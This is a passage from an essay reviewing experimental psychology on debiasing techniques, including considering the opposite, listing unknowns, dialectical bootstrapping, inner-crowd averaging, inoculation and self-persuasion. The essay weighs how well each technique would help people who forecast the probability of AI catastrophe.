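This makes sense if people already believe they are being fair. Telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, but they can follow an instruction to ask whether they would have trusted the same study if it had found the opposite. Perceptronics reports a similar pattern for overconfidence. Neither raising the stakes nor urging people to be careful reduced it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was, also persisted despite warnings, but it shrank when people wrote down how they would have explained an outcome that didn't happen.

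Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining another plausible outcome could reduce bias, even if that outcome wasn't the exact opposite of the original judgement. This is useful for AI forecasts because "no catastrophe" covers very different futures, such as AI progress stalling or very capable systems turning out to be easy to control.

Lord and colleagues measured even-handedness, not accuracy. A person can be equally strict with two bad studies and still end up with the wrong view.

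The same problem affects research on bargaining. Students who play one side in a legal dispute tend to overestimate the strength of their case after only half an hour of preparation, and then fail to reach a deal. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had negotiators write down the weaknesses of their own case beforehand, which reduced the bias and made them more likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the original experiments on the bias in 2019 and found it again, but their replication provides no evidence on the remedy. Two people can also settle on a number that is wrong, so worried and sceptical AI forecasters may move closer together without becoming more accurate.

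Anchoring, a third kind of bias, pulls people's judgements towards a number they have just seen. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer showed experts a figure, which influenced their judgement less if they listed arguments against it. Listing arguments against 10% could help somebody whose AI risk forecast is close to 10% mainly because they keep hearing that number.

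In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of the arguments were additive. Considering the opposite shifted the estimate by a separate amount and left the anchor's effect in place. It would presumably also shift a good estimate made by someone who had ignored the anchor.

### Predictions about real events

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) tested whether people are less confident about future events than about quiz questions, whose answers already exist. In three experiments, they had people predict events due within the next month, such as elections and sports results, and compared their confidence with that of people answering quiz questions of the same difficulty. They found "almost no difference whatsoever", according to Perceptronics' report. An earlier study had suggested that people are less confident about the future, but it hadn't matched difficulty,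 and its future events were easier to get right than its past ones.

Overconfidence in quizzes is therefore a fair guide to overconfidence in forecasts for the next month, but listing reasons may not work equally well for both.

In 1985, Stephen Hoch studied business students looking for jobs. They tended to overestimate their prospects, and their predictions became more accurate when they listed reasons they might not succeed. Listing reasons they would succeed made no difference. *Addressing unrealistic optimism with counterfactual reasoning in an employability module* (Hanson and Burke, 2021) extended this to students predicting their grades. Those who listed reasons they wouldn't get a good grade were less likely to be unrealistically optimistic.

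But they were also more likely to get a good grade. Perhaps thinking about failure made them work harder, and part of the gain came from their grades rising towards their predictions. Someone who argues against their own forecast for 2100 can't expect to change the outcome in this way. Hanson and Burke describe their sample as small, so this is a modest replication.

The largest test on real events had a different result. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within a year, name the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and state the probability of achieving it. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 of these cases. The lawyers had given themselves a 64.3% chance on average, and 57% achieved their goal.

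The researchers randomly chose 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons why they might fail before they estimated their chance of success. These lawyers gave themselves a 64.3% chance on average, the same as the other 269. In both groups, lawyers who were more than 60% confident were clearly overconfident.

The only difference was that lawyers who put their chances below 45% tended to be too pessimistic if they hadn't listed reasons first. This comparison involved just 65 people and was one of six, one for each confidence range, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

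Could the study have missed a real effect? Going by the spread of the answers, it could have missed a fall in confidence of up to about 3.7 points. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers became only 2.3 points less confident in the first experiment, so the two results are compatible. The volunteers also gained by picking better answers, and a lawyer can't do that by switching to the other side's case. Trial lawyers may also think about the weaknesses of a case anyway, in which case the request added little. (Eighteen of those the researchers asked declined to give even one reason.)

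AI risk forecasters are more like the lawyers than the quiz volunteers, because they have usually thought about the question for a long time, have often taken a side in public, and already know the main objections.

The lawyers also show how little people can learn from experience if they don't write their predictions down. Those with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest. When the researchers followed up without reminding the lawyers of their original goals, 66% said they had achieved them, nine percentage points more than actually had. Mondaq's *Do lawyers experience unconscious bias in evaluating client positions* reports a similar conclusion from a researcher named Jeklic, that lawyers' bias towards their own side is hard to correct.

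### Listing what you don't know

Walters and colleagues think overconfidence comes partly from forgetting about missing information. Their alternative to considering the opposite is to write down what you would need to know to answer but don't. If the question is which of four cars has the largest engine, you might write "I don't know what a CX-5 is". This doesn't favour either side, because the missing fact could support or undermine your answer.

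In the test with four possible answers, students who listed two unknowns were 56.8% confident and overconfident by 15.5 points, compared with 61.1% and 23.5 points for those who wrote nothing. In the test with two answers, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Both reductions in overconfidence were statistically significant, so the same team has successfully repeated this method at least once.

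Walters and colleagues describe it as more effective than considering the alternative. It lowered confidence more in both tests, but the difference in overconfidence could be due to chance in both. They also point out that considering the alternative can help people find the right answer, as it did for their students, and suggest combining the two methods.

To check whether the method harms people who are already well calibrated, Walters and colleagues separated topics on which people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, from topics on which they weren't, such as the populations of American states. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on the first kind of topic. On the second, underconfidence rose from 2.6 points to 3.9, which could be chance. This is encouraging, but the difference in the method's effect between the two kinds of topic narrowly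 missed statistical significance.

It is less clear how listing unknowns should change an AI risk forecast, because the effect depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. Walters and colleagues expect people who notice more unknowns to move towards giving every possible answer the same probability, which is 50% each for two answers and 25% each for four. A forecaster who starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe would therefore move towards 50% if the only two outcomes were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". If the forecaster instead used five outcomes, as Grace and colleagues did, and gave the worst one 20%, noticing the same unknowns would leave that forecast unchanged.

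The method also works only for gaps that people can recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If the analyst knows that such weapons need enriched uranium but hasn't thought about it, the exercise can remind them that nobody knows whether Iraq has any. An analyst who has never heard of enriched uranium can't list it. With AI systems that don't exist yet, even experts may not know of the factors they would need to list.

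## Does averaging a first estimate with an opposing one help?

Listing reasons leaves it to the forecaster to decide how far to move, if at all. Dialectical bootstrapping takes away that decision by requiring a second number and then averaging. Herzog and Hertwig gave people four steps to follow:

1. Suppose your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of some reasons why, such as an assumption that might not hold.
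3. Work out what those reasons imply, and whether the estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make another estimate from this new point of view.

### Guessing dates

In Herzog and Hertwig's 2009 experiment, 101 students at the University of Basel guessed the dates of 40 events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity, without knowing that they would have to guess again. Then 50 of them followed the four steps with their first guesses in front of them, while the other 51 just guessed again without seeing theirs.

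The first guesses were off by about 131 years. Answering "1700" every time would have been off by about 100, though the students presumably didn't know the range of dates. For each student, Herzog and Hertwig calculated the median percentage by which averaging the two guesses reduced the error on a question. The typical reduction was 4.1% for students who followed the four steps and 0.3% for those who just guessed again. Averaging the first guess with another randomly chosen student's guess would have reduced the error by 7.1%.

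The four steps didn't help everybody. Of the 50 students, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

The groups also had different incentives. Students who followed the four steps had a better chance of winning an iPod if the better of their two guesses was close, so a wild second guess couldn't hurt their chances. For the others, one of the two guesses was picked at random to count. Herzog and Hertwig therefore had another 50 students guess twice without the four steps and counted the better guess. The gain was still only 0.7%.

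### The dispute over the gain

In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), White and Antonakis reanalysed the same data and found that the four steps had no advantage. Students who just guessed again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with 1% for students who followed the four steps. Averaging two identical guesses gives a gain of zero, and these zeros were common enough that the median gain was zero for 29 of the 51 students who just guessed again.

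White and Antonakis instead subtracted each student's median error after averaging from their median error before averaging. By this measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, as did the extra group of 50.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two students start with the same errors on five questions. The table gives their errors, in years, after averaging.

| Question | Error of first guess | After just guessing again | After the four steps |
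|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 140 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 210 |
| **Median percentage gain** | | **0%** | **6.25%** |
| **Fall in median error** | | **10 years** | **10 years** |
| **Fall in mean error** | | **6 years** | **2 years** |

By Herzog and Hertwig's measure, the student who followed the four steps did better than the student who just guessed again. By White and Antonakis's measure, the two did equally well, and by mean error, the student who just guessed again did better.

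Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people really are reluctant to change their answers, so if an instruction overcomes that reluctance, this should count in its favor. They accepted that the instruction's advantage depends on the measure used.

Their defence is reasonable, but changing more answers helps only if the changes are improvements, and White and Antonakis found no evidence that the extra changes were. If the benefit comes from getting people to change their answers at all, telling them to give a different number might work just as well. White and Antonakis's other measures don't quite rule out a real advantage for the four steps. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, median error fell almost twice as much with the four steps as in the original comparison group. But that difference could be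 due to chance, and the extra group did nearly as well as the students who followed the four steps.

For a forecaster, the mean matters more than the median, because a few bad misses can greatly worsen a Brier score. Neither side used the mean for these data. White and Antonakis explain that some guesses were extreme enough to dominate it.

### Later tests of the four steps

Herzog and Hertwig did use each person's mean error in their 2014 experiment, in which 285 students answered 20 questions, such as what percentage of the world's people aged 15 or over can read and write. Averaging reduced the error by 1.9% for students who followed the four steps and didn't reduce it for those who just guessed again. The 95% range for the difference ran from −0.2 to 4.1 percentage points, so the steps probably help a little but may not help at all.

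In the same experiment, a group of 94 students had to think of reasons why they might be wrong before entering their first estimate. Those estimates were off by 17.0 percentage points on average, compared with about 18.6 for everyone else's first estimates. This 8% reduction in error was roughly four times what averaging achieved. Considering objections before making an estimate may therefore improve accuracy more than averaging in a second estimate later.

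An independent team had less success with the four steps. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people about the lifespans, brain weights and sleeping habits of ten animals. They also varied whether people could see their first guesses, which Herzog and Hertwig had shown only to the group following the four steps. Averaging beat the first guess about 52% of the time with the four steps and about 53% of the time without them. This measure ignores the size of the gains. Gomilsek and colleagues conclude that another strategy, estimating from two similar animals, worked better than the four steps. (It's less clear what the two similar animals would be for advanced AI.)

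*From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a reanalysis of several data sets, found that crowds using dialectical bootstrapping were less accurate, on average, in their second estimates than in their first. Averaging the two can still help even when the second is worse, but the result suggests that the four steps don't usually lead people to better information.

Part of the problem may be the third step, where people decide whether their first estimate was too high or too low. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) tested this decision in nine studies with 8,465 participants. Everyone guessed the same figure twice, such as the percentage of survey respondents more interested in politics than in sports. Before the second guess, some had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than their first guess.

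People who simply guess again tend to move towards the middle of the scale, as you would expect if each guess contains random error. Those who had to pick a direction first were more likely to move further from the middle, for example from 70% to 78%. In the first five studies, about three quarters of the first guesses were already too far from the middle, so moving further out usually made the guess less accurate. In a laboratory study of 457 people, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 55.2% of the time when people simply guessed again and 49.1% of the time when they picked a direction first.

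Herzog and Hertwig's students only had to think about the direction, not state it, so the effect on them may have been weaker. But someone who argues against an AI risk forecast has nearly always picked a direction before starting.

### 1.2 million guesses at a casino

Laboratory gains of 2% or 4% are hard to measure precisely with a few hundred students. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used much more data. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many pearls, diamonds or chips were in a giant champagne glass, and split €100,000 among those who came closest. Nobody asked the players to argue with themselves, so the competitions show how much an ordinary second guess improves accuracy.

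About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. In 2013 the mean squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 3.12 for their first guesses, 2.73 for their second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by 21% in 2013, 19% in 2014 and 14% in 2015. These reductions look larger than those from the date experiment partly because they are measured in squared error. A 21% fall in squared error is about an 11% fall in the typical size of the error. Some of the gain also came because second guesses were better than first ones, perhaps because players had talked to each other or found a better way to count.

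Averaging helped more when players waited between guesses. It cut squared error by 16–18%, relative to the average for the two separate guesses, when players entered both at once, and by about 30% when they entered them more than five weeks apart. With the longer gap, the correlation between the guesses was about 0.5 instead of over 0.8, and the guesses fell on opposite sides of the true number more than 25% of the time instead of about 15%. However, players chose when to guess again, so those who came back weeks later may have differed in other ways.

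Experiments have given mixed results on whether it helps to wait before making a second estimate. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler randomly assigned 428 people to answer eight general-knowledge questions again either immediately or three weeks later. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging a person's two guesses was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people when the second guess was immediate, and 1.32 people when it came three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), but didn't find the benefit of waiting, according to van Dolder and van den Assem.

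If waiting does work, a forecaster could write down an estimate, make another a month later without looking at the first, and average the two. This requires no arguing. But news also arrives during that month, so the average may include outdated information, which wasn't a problem when estimating the number of pearls in a glass.

Asking somebody else was much better than guessing again. To explain why, van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error of a guess into a bias μ that all players share, a personal bias with variance τ², and noise with variance σ². The mean squared error of the average of *t* guesses by one player is:

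μ² + τ² + σ²/*t*

For one guess from each of *T* players, it is:

μ² + (τ² + σ²)/*T*

Averaging unlimited guesses from one player removes the noise but not the personal bias. Setting the two expressions equal gives *T* = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data, the personal bias had about twice the variance of the noise, so the average of one player's unlimited guesses was about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.5 people. Spreading the guesses over many weeks raised this number to just under two.

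An opposing estimate is meant to change the personal bias, so the casino data don't set an upper limit on how much dialectical bootstrapping could help, but they do show how much of the error it would have to remove to match talking to one other person. Neither method removes the shared bias, which in 2015 left the players' geometric mean 86% too high. If everyone who forecasts AI risk makes the same mistake, asking a colleague won't correct it.

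Averaging a person's own guesses also helps only if those guesses differ. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging each person's guesses normally helped, but after 12 practice rounds with feedback the guesses were so accurate and so similar that it no longer did. AI risk forecasters don't get that feedback. Someone who has been saying 20% for years may say 20% again just because they remember it, and then their guesses will be as similar as the trained participants' guesses but not as accurate.

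### Answering as someone you disagree with

You can also get an opposing estimate by imagining another person. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to make their second estimate as a friend they often disagree with would. In five experiments with 6,425 participants and 53,086 estimates, averaging this estimate with the first was more accurate than averaging the first with an ordinary second guess. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* reports that imagining a friend they usually agree with was no better than guessing again, so the disagreement seems to have mattered.

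Fiechter (2024) reanalysed the data in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* and called the benefit illusory. The original statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others, but assumed that imagining the friend helped equally on all of them. Suppose it helps a lot on two questions out of ten and does nothing on the rest. With thousands of participants, you can be very sure of the average effect on those ten questions, but another ten might show no effect. When Fiechter let the effect vary between questions, the data no longer provided good evidence of an overall gain.

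The original experiments used between 6 and 12 questions each. One of them, with 880 participants and 10 questions, had only a 27% chance of detecting a modest effect under the stricter model, as Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025) acknowledge in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*. They ran three new experiments with 2,884 participants. Two of these used 120 questions with percentage answers, such as how much of the world's tea China produces, and each participant answered ten. The last used 30 questions.

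Imagining the friend produced more varied estimates. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 35–42% of the time, compared with 18–22% for people who just guessed again, and the correlation between them was 0.33 instead of about 0.76. But this didn't reliably improve accuracy. Averaging in the friend's answer helped more on average than averaging in a second guess in all three experiments, but the difference was distinguishable from chance only in the second, and barely.

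The benefit depended on the question. Van de Calseyde and Efendić called a question difficult if people's first guesses were far from the truth. The table gives the number of questions on which imagining the friend did better than guessing again.

| Difficulty | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5 of 15 |
| Moderately easy | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | not used |
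| Moderately difficult | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 | not used |
| Most difficult | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 15 |

In the first two experiments, Van de Calseyde and Efendić used the same first guesses to measure both how difficult a question was and how much averaging helped. A question on which people happened to guess badly would therefore look difficult and also leave more room for improvement. They avoided this problem in the third experiment by using the earlier results to choose the easy and difficult questions in advance, and that experiment showed the clearest difference between the two kinds of question.

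This is what you would expect from the arithmetic of averaging, but it is hard to use because you can't tell whether your first guess was far out without knowing the answer. Van de Calseyde and Efendić got similar results when they instead called a question difficult if people's first guesses varied a lot. You can check that without knowing the answer, and AI risk forecasts vary enormously, which is probably the best argument for trying the method on them.

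### When the truth is near 0% or 100%

In the last of the 2022 experiments, however, people who imagined a disagreeing friend ended up with less accurate averages than those who didn't. The question was what percentage of American adults own a cell phone, and the answer was 95%. In *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, a poster about the same experiments, Van de Calseyde and Efendić describe the method as "much worse" when the answer is close to either end of the scale.

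Near the end of a scale, an estimate can be far off in only one direction. Suppose the true figure is 2% and you guess 5%. A second guess below 5% will improve the average, but any higher guess will make it worse. If your imaginary friend says 40%, the average is 22.5%, and your error grows from 3 percentage points to 20.5. The phone question was probably also easy, since most people know that nearly every adult has one, so the difficulty effect may partly explain this exception.

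By contrast, Gaertig and Simmons found that picking a direction (saying whether the first guess was too high or too low) helped on questions with extreme answers, such as what percentage of respondents had tried bungee jumping (5%) or owned a TV (95%). On these questions, the average beat the first guess 57.9% of the time when people picked a direction and 53.1% of the time when they didn't. When asked whether their guess about bungee jumping is too high or too low, people are more likely to lower it, which is usually right because people tend to overestimate very small quantities.

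The two methods therefore push estimates in different directions. Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, and the best possible evidence would support 1%. Asking whether 5% is too high will probably improve the estimate, and imagining a friend who says 40% will make it worse. The reverse is true if the evidence would support 30%. To choose the right method, the forecaster would already have to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is.

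Averaging is riskiest for forecasters with very low numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median forecast was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among worried participants. If a sceptic at 0.12% imagines a colleague at 20%, the plain average is about 10%, which is 84 times the original forecast. That is an improvement only if the best-supported chance is above about 5%. The log-odds average is 1.7%, which is an improvement only if the best-supported chance is above about 0.9%. For someone with a very low forecast who still wants to try this, log-odds are probably the better choice, because the plain average is almost the same whether the original forecast is 0.12% or 0.001%.

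### Facts and forecasts

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions about facts. Herzog and Hertwig's review *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2014) reports gains for estimates of proportions, historical dates and correlations, but mixed evidence for questions whose answers have no obvious limits and for estimates of what other people think.

A few studies did use real forecasts. Herzog and Hertwig briefly mention one in which people predicted how well each party would do in the 2007 Swiss election, once from their own perspective and once from that of somebody unlike them. Averaging the two predictions helped about as much as it did with historical dates.

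Gaertig and Simmons had 610 people predict the winners and margins of eight upcoming basketball games. To reduce the effect of luck, they compared predictions with the betting market's expected margin instead of the final score. The average of a person's two predictions was closer than the first 54.8% of the time when people just guessed again, and 50.4% when they first picked a direction. In another study, 1,191 people predicted share prices two weeks ahead. As before, picking a direction led to more extreme second guesses, but Gaertig and Simmons caution against reading much into the accuracy results because prices move so randomly over two weeks.

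An AI risk forecast is a probability, whereas vote shares, winning margins and share prices are quantities. In 2000 the psychologist Dan Ariely and colleagues studied averaging probability estimates, both across people and within one person. Gaertig and Simmons count this among the studies in which averaging one person's guesses helped, though less than averaging different people's. But it came nine years before Herzog and Hertwig introduced opposing estimates, so it can't show whether arguing against your first estimate helps more than simply estimating again. None of the experiments on the four steps or the disagreeing friend had people forecast the probability of real events and then scored those forecasts against what happened.

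### Do people average if nobody makes them?

In most of these experiments the researchers averaged the estimates, but a forecaster working alone has to choose to do it. Johannes Müller-Trede (2011) had people follow the four steps, showed them both of their estimates, and asked for a final answer. According to Herzog and Hertwig, about half of the participants usually gave an answer between the two. About a quarter usually picked one of the two or switched between strategies, and another quarter tended to give a number outside the range, as if they had started again.

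Herzog and Hertwig's 2014 experiment had the same final stage. Of the students who had followed the four steps, 62% usually combined their estimates, compared with 41% of those who had just guessed again. They were also more likely to give the two numbers similar weight when the numbers were far apart, which suggests they were hedging. Even so, only about one in ten usually came close to a plain average.

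Their final answers were off by 18.3 percentage points on average, and a plain average of their first two estimates would have been off by 18.2. For those who had considered objections from the start, the figures were 17.2 and 16.6. People who argue against their own AI risk forecast and then revise it as they see fit rely on the same kind of final judgement, which did slightly worse in this experiment than averaging the two estimates.

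## When does arguing the other side strengthen the original belief?

People who are free to revise their forecast after arguing the other side can instead decide they were right all along. Psychologists have found several ways this happens. They have also found that people who have to argue for a position tend to come to believe it, so the same exercise can strengthen or weaken belief in the original forecast.

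### Running out of reasons

Arguing the other side can go wrong when somebody takes the exercise seriously and tries to list as many opposing reasons as possible. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) showed this with students who read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most of the students were also told who had won, with some hearing that it was the British and others that it was the Gurkhas. Some of those who were told an outcome then listed either two or ten ways the war could have gone the other way.

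In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the reported outcome of a war was if nobody had told them about it. Students who didn't know the outcome put it at 48.3% on average. Those who knew it and listed no alternatives said 58.2%, an increase that reflects ordinary hindsight bias. Students who had to list two ways the war could have gone differently said 54.3%, but those who had to list ten said 68%, so looking for more alternatives made the outcome seem more inevitable.

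The students who had to find ten alternatives found 8.8 on average and typically rated the difficulty at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those who had to find two. Sanna and colleagues think people took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives.

Two related papers suggest that the feeling of difficulty matters in itself, though a long list may also strengthen the original belief because its last few reasons are poor and make the whole case look weak. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternatives also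 rated the known outcome as more likely. Frowning shouldn't make people's reasons worse, so poor reasons probably don't explain that result.

The groups in the war experiments had only about 20 students each. Listing two alternatives didn't clearly help either, since the fall from 58.2% to 54.3% could be due to chance.

Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, who became less overconfident, also tried to write down every reason they could think of, but they weren't given a number to reach. A forecaster listing opposing reasons should probably stop when they run out, instead of aiming for ten.

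Difficulty in finding reasons for a view can be evidence against it, because reasons are harder to find when there are few of them. But the difficulty is easy to misread. A sceptic who tries to list ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and gets stuck after six, may conclude that the risk is even lower than they thought. But they may have got stuck because they have read little about the subject, and the risk could still be high if one of the six is likely.

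### Winning an argument with yourself

Arguing the other side can also leave the forecast unchanged but make the forecaster surer of it. In 2002 the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported several experiments in which people resisted an argument against their attitude and became more certain of it. This happened only when they believed the argument was strong, and their certainty didn't change when they believed it was weak.

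In later experiments, people became more certain mainly when they thought carefully about the message and when it came from an expert. Those who felt they had argued against it badly became less certain, even though they hadn't changed their minds.

In 2004, Derek Rucker and Petty studied people who tried to find fault with a message, failed, and were persuaded by it. These people ended up more certain of their new view than people who had thought about the message without looking for faults, presumably because the first group felt they had checked the message for flaws.

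AI risk forecasters who pick their own objections may be especially prone to unearned certainty. Many of them think hard about the subject and take their objections from experts, and resisting an argument made people more certain under those conditions.

Extra certainty makes a forecaster update less when better evidence arrives, which leaves her forecast less accurate. Suppose a forecaster at 20% reads a careful analysis that supports 8%. If she gives her own number half the weight, she moves to 14%. If she has become more certain and gives it three quarters of the weight, she moves only to 17%. If 8% is the best-supported figure, the avoidable part of her expected Brier score is 0.0036 in the first case and 0.0081 in the second.

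*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, rather than always strengthening the attitude. On that view, a forecaster who becomes certain that the arguments are evenly balanced could stay quite easy to persuade.

### Beating a weak opponent

The objections people raise against their own views are often weak, and refuting a weak objection can make them more resistant to strong ones. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared this effect to vaccination, and psychologists still call it inoculation.

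McGuire used beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that you should brush your teeth regularly. People who had first seen a weakened attack on the belief, along with a rebuttal, resisted a later strong attack much better. Reading arguments in favour of the belief gave no clear protection. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis found that the protection extended to objections the rebuttal hadn't covered, so somebody who has rebutted one bad argument may be harder to persuade with an unrelated good one.

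Health campaigns can use this effect deliberately. A psychology textbook from eCampusOntario gives the example of telling a person called Magritte why her friends might want her to smoke, for instance because it looks "cool", so that she can prepare her answers. A sceptic about AI risk who argues the other side by imagining robots that turn evil unintentionally does much the same thing to themselves.

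Arguing the other side may strengthen the original belief only if people work out their own replies. In *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien, 2002), people listened to a persuasive message and then copied out statements. Copying someone else's counterarguments didn't make them more resistant to persuasion. This is only one experiment, and copying is a rather passive way to use an argument.

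Inoculation is probably a bigger danger for newcomers than for people who have forecast AI risk for years. McGuire chose to test beliefs that his participants had hardly ever heard anyone attack, and few people with a published forecast are in that position. Strengthening a belief this way isn't always a mistake, because the belief may be correct, as his participants' beliefs about dental care were.

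### Reading the evidence your own way

A forecaster who looks up the other side's evidence, instead of inventing it, may judge it more harshly than their own. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the classic demonstration of this in 1979. They had 48 students, half of them for capital punishment and half against, read about two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that supported its view was the better one. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. (It is also the bias that Lord and colleagues later reduced by telling people to consider the opposite.)

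The students also said that reading the two studies had made their views more extreme. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the students' own reports.

People may judge arguments more fairly if they expect to argue the other side. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialised, and then told them which side they would have to defend in an essay. Before writing, they judged whether each of ten arguments was valid. Another 48 students judged the same arguments without expecting to write an essay.

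The table gives their average scores. A score of +10 means accepting every argument for specialised education and rejecting every argument for general education, and −10 means the reverse.

| What students expected to do | Favoured specialised education | Favoured general education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No essay | +2.00 | −3.44 | 5.44 |
| Defend their own view | +4.08 | −3.87 | 7.95 |
| Argue against their own view | +1.70 | 0.00 | 1.70 |

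Greenwald concluded that people who expect to argue against their own view judge arguments without bias. His figures support this for only one of the two groups. The scores of students who favoured general education went from −3.44 to zero, but students who favoured specialised education scored about the same whether they expected to argue against it or to write nothing. In an earlier version with 66 students, both groups judged the arguments more evenly when they expected to argue against their own view than when they expected to defend it. Every student in that version expected to write an essay, so part of the difference may have come from students becoming more biased when they expected to defend their view.

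The students' opinions moved towards the side they expected to defend, even though they never wrote the essays. Greenwald suspected that people might weigh opposing arguments fairly only when the arguments are new to them, because they already have rebuttals to the familiar ones. If so, a veteran AI risk forecaster would gain little from rereading the usual objections and more from looking for new ones.

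### Borrowing an opponent's point of view

Imagining an opponent made people take the other side less seriously in experiments by Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker, described in Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019). The researchers recruited 484 Reddit users and told them they would discuss universal health care with someone from the opposite political camp. Some just listed reasons why a person might disagree with them. Others first imagined their debate partner's life and feelings, then listed reasons that person might give.

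People moved 1.52 points towards the other side on a 100-point scale when they just listed reasons, and 0.39 points when they imagined their opponent. In a second experiment, on universal basic income with 1,200 people, the shifts were 5.51 and 1.72 points.

The researchers think that people who imagine an opponent come up with arguments that appeal to the opponent's values instead of their own. In the second experiment, people who imagined someone who shared their politics but disagreed with them about basic income changed their minds more than people who simply listed reasons.

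A sceptic about AI risk might therefore do better to imagine another sceptic who has become worried than someone who has always predicted disaster. Imagining an opponent made the exercise less persuasive, but none of these groups became more attached to their original view on average.

This also complicates Van de Calseyde and Efendić's method of answering as a friend you often disagree with. If no researcher averages the two answers, someone who imagines the friend's answer may barely change their own.

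### Do people move away from opposing evidence?

Political scientists call it a "backfire effect" when people who see evidence against a belief come to hold it more strongly. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared posts from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats showed no clear change.

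Larger studies have rarely found that opposing evidence strengthens people's original beliefs. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people, and none of them backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment, and found no sign that evidence people disliked moved their views in the opposite direction. In a study of social media users, Ro'ee Levy (2021) found that news from the other side reduced hostility towards the opposing party but didn't change people's political opinions.

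A forecaster who reads opposing evidence will probably keep the same forecast or move it slightly towards that evidence. But the disappearance of the political backfire effect doesn't settle what happens when people argue with themselves, because Wood and Porter's participants read a correction that somebody else had written. Sanna and colleagues' students had no new evidence, and the difficulty of thinking of any misled them.

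Moving too little can also be a failure. If good evidence should move a forecast from 20% to 10% and it only moves to 19%, the forecast is still far too high, even though the original belief hasn't grown stronger.

### Coming to believe your assigned side

People who argue for a position often persuade themselves of it. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks arguing for predictions while other students listened. One prediction, which turned out to be wrong, was that most cinemas would soon close. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the prediction than the listeners did.

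The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and can't look anything up.

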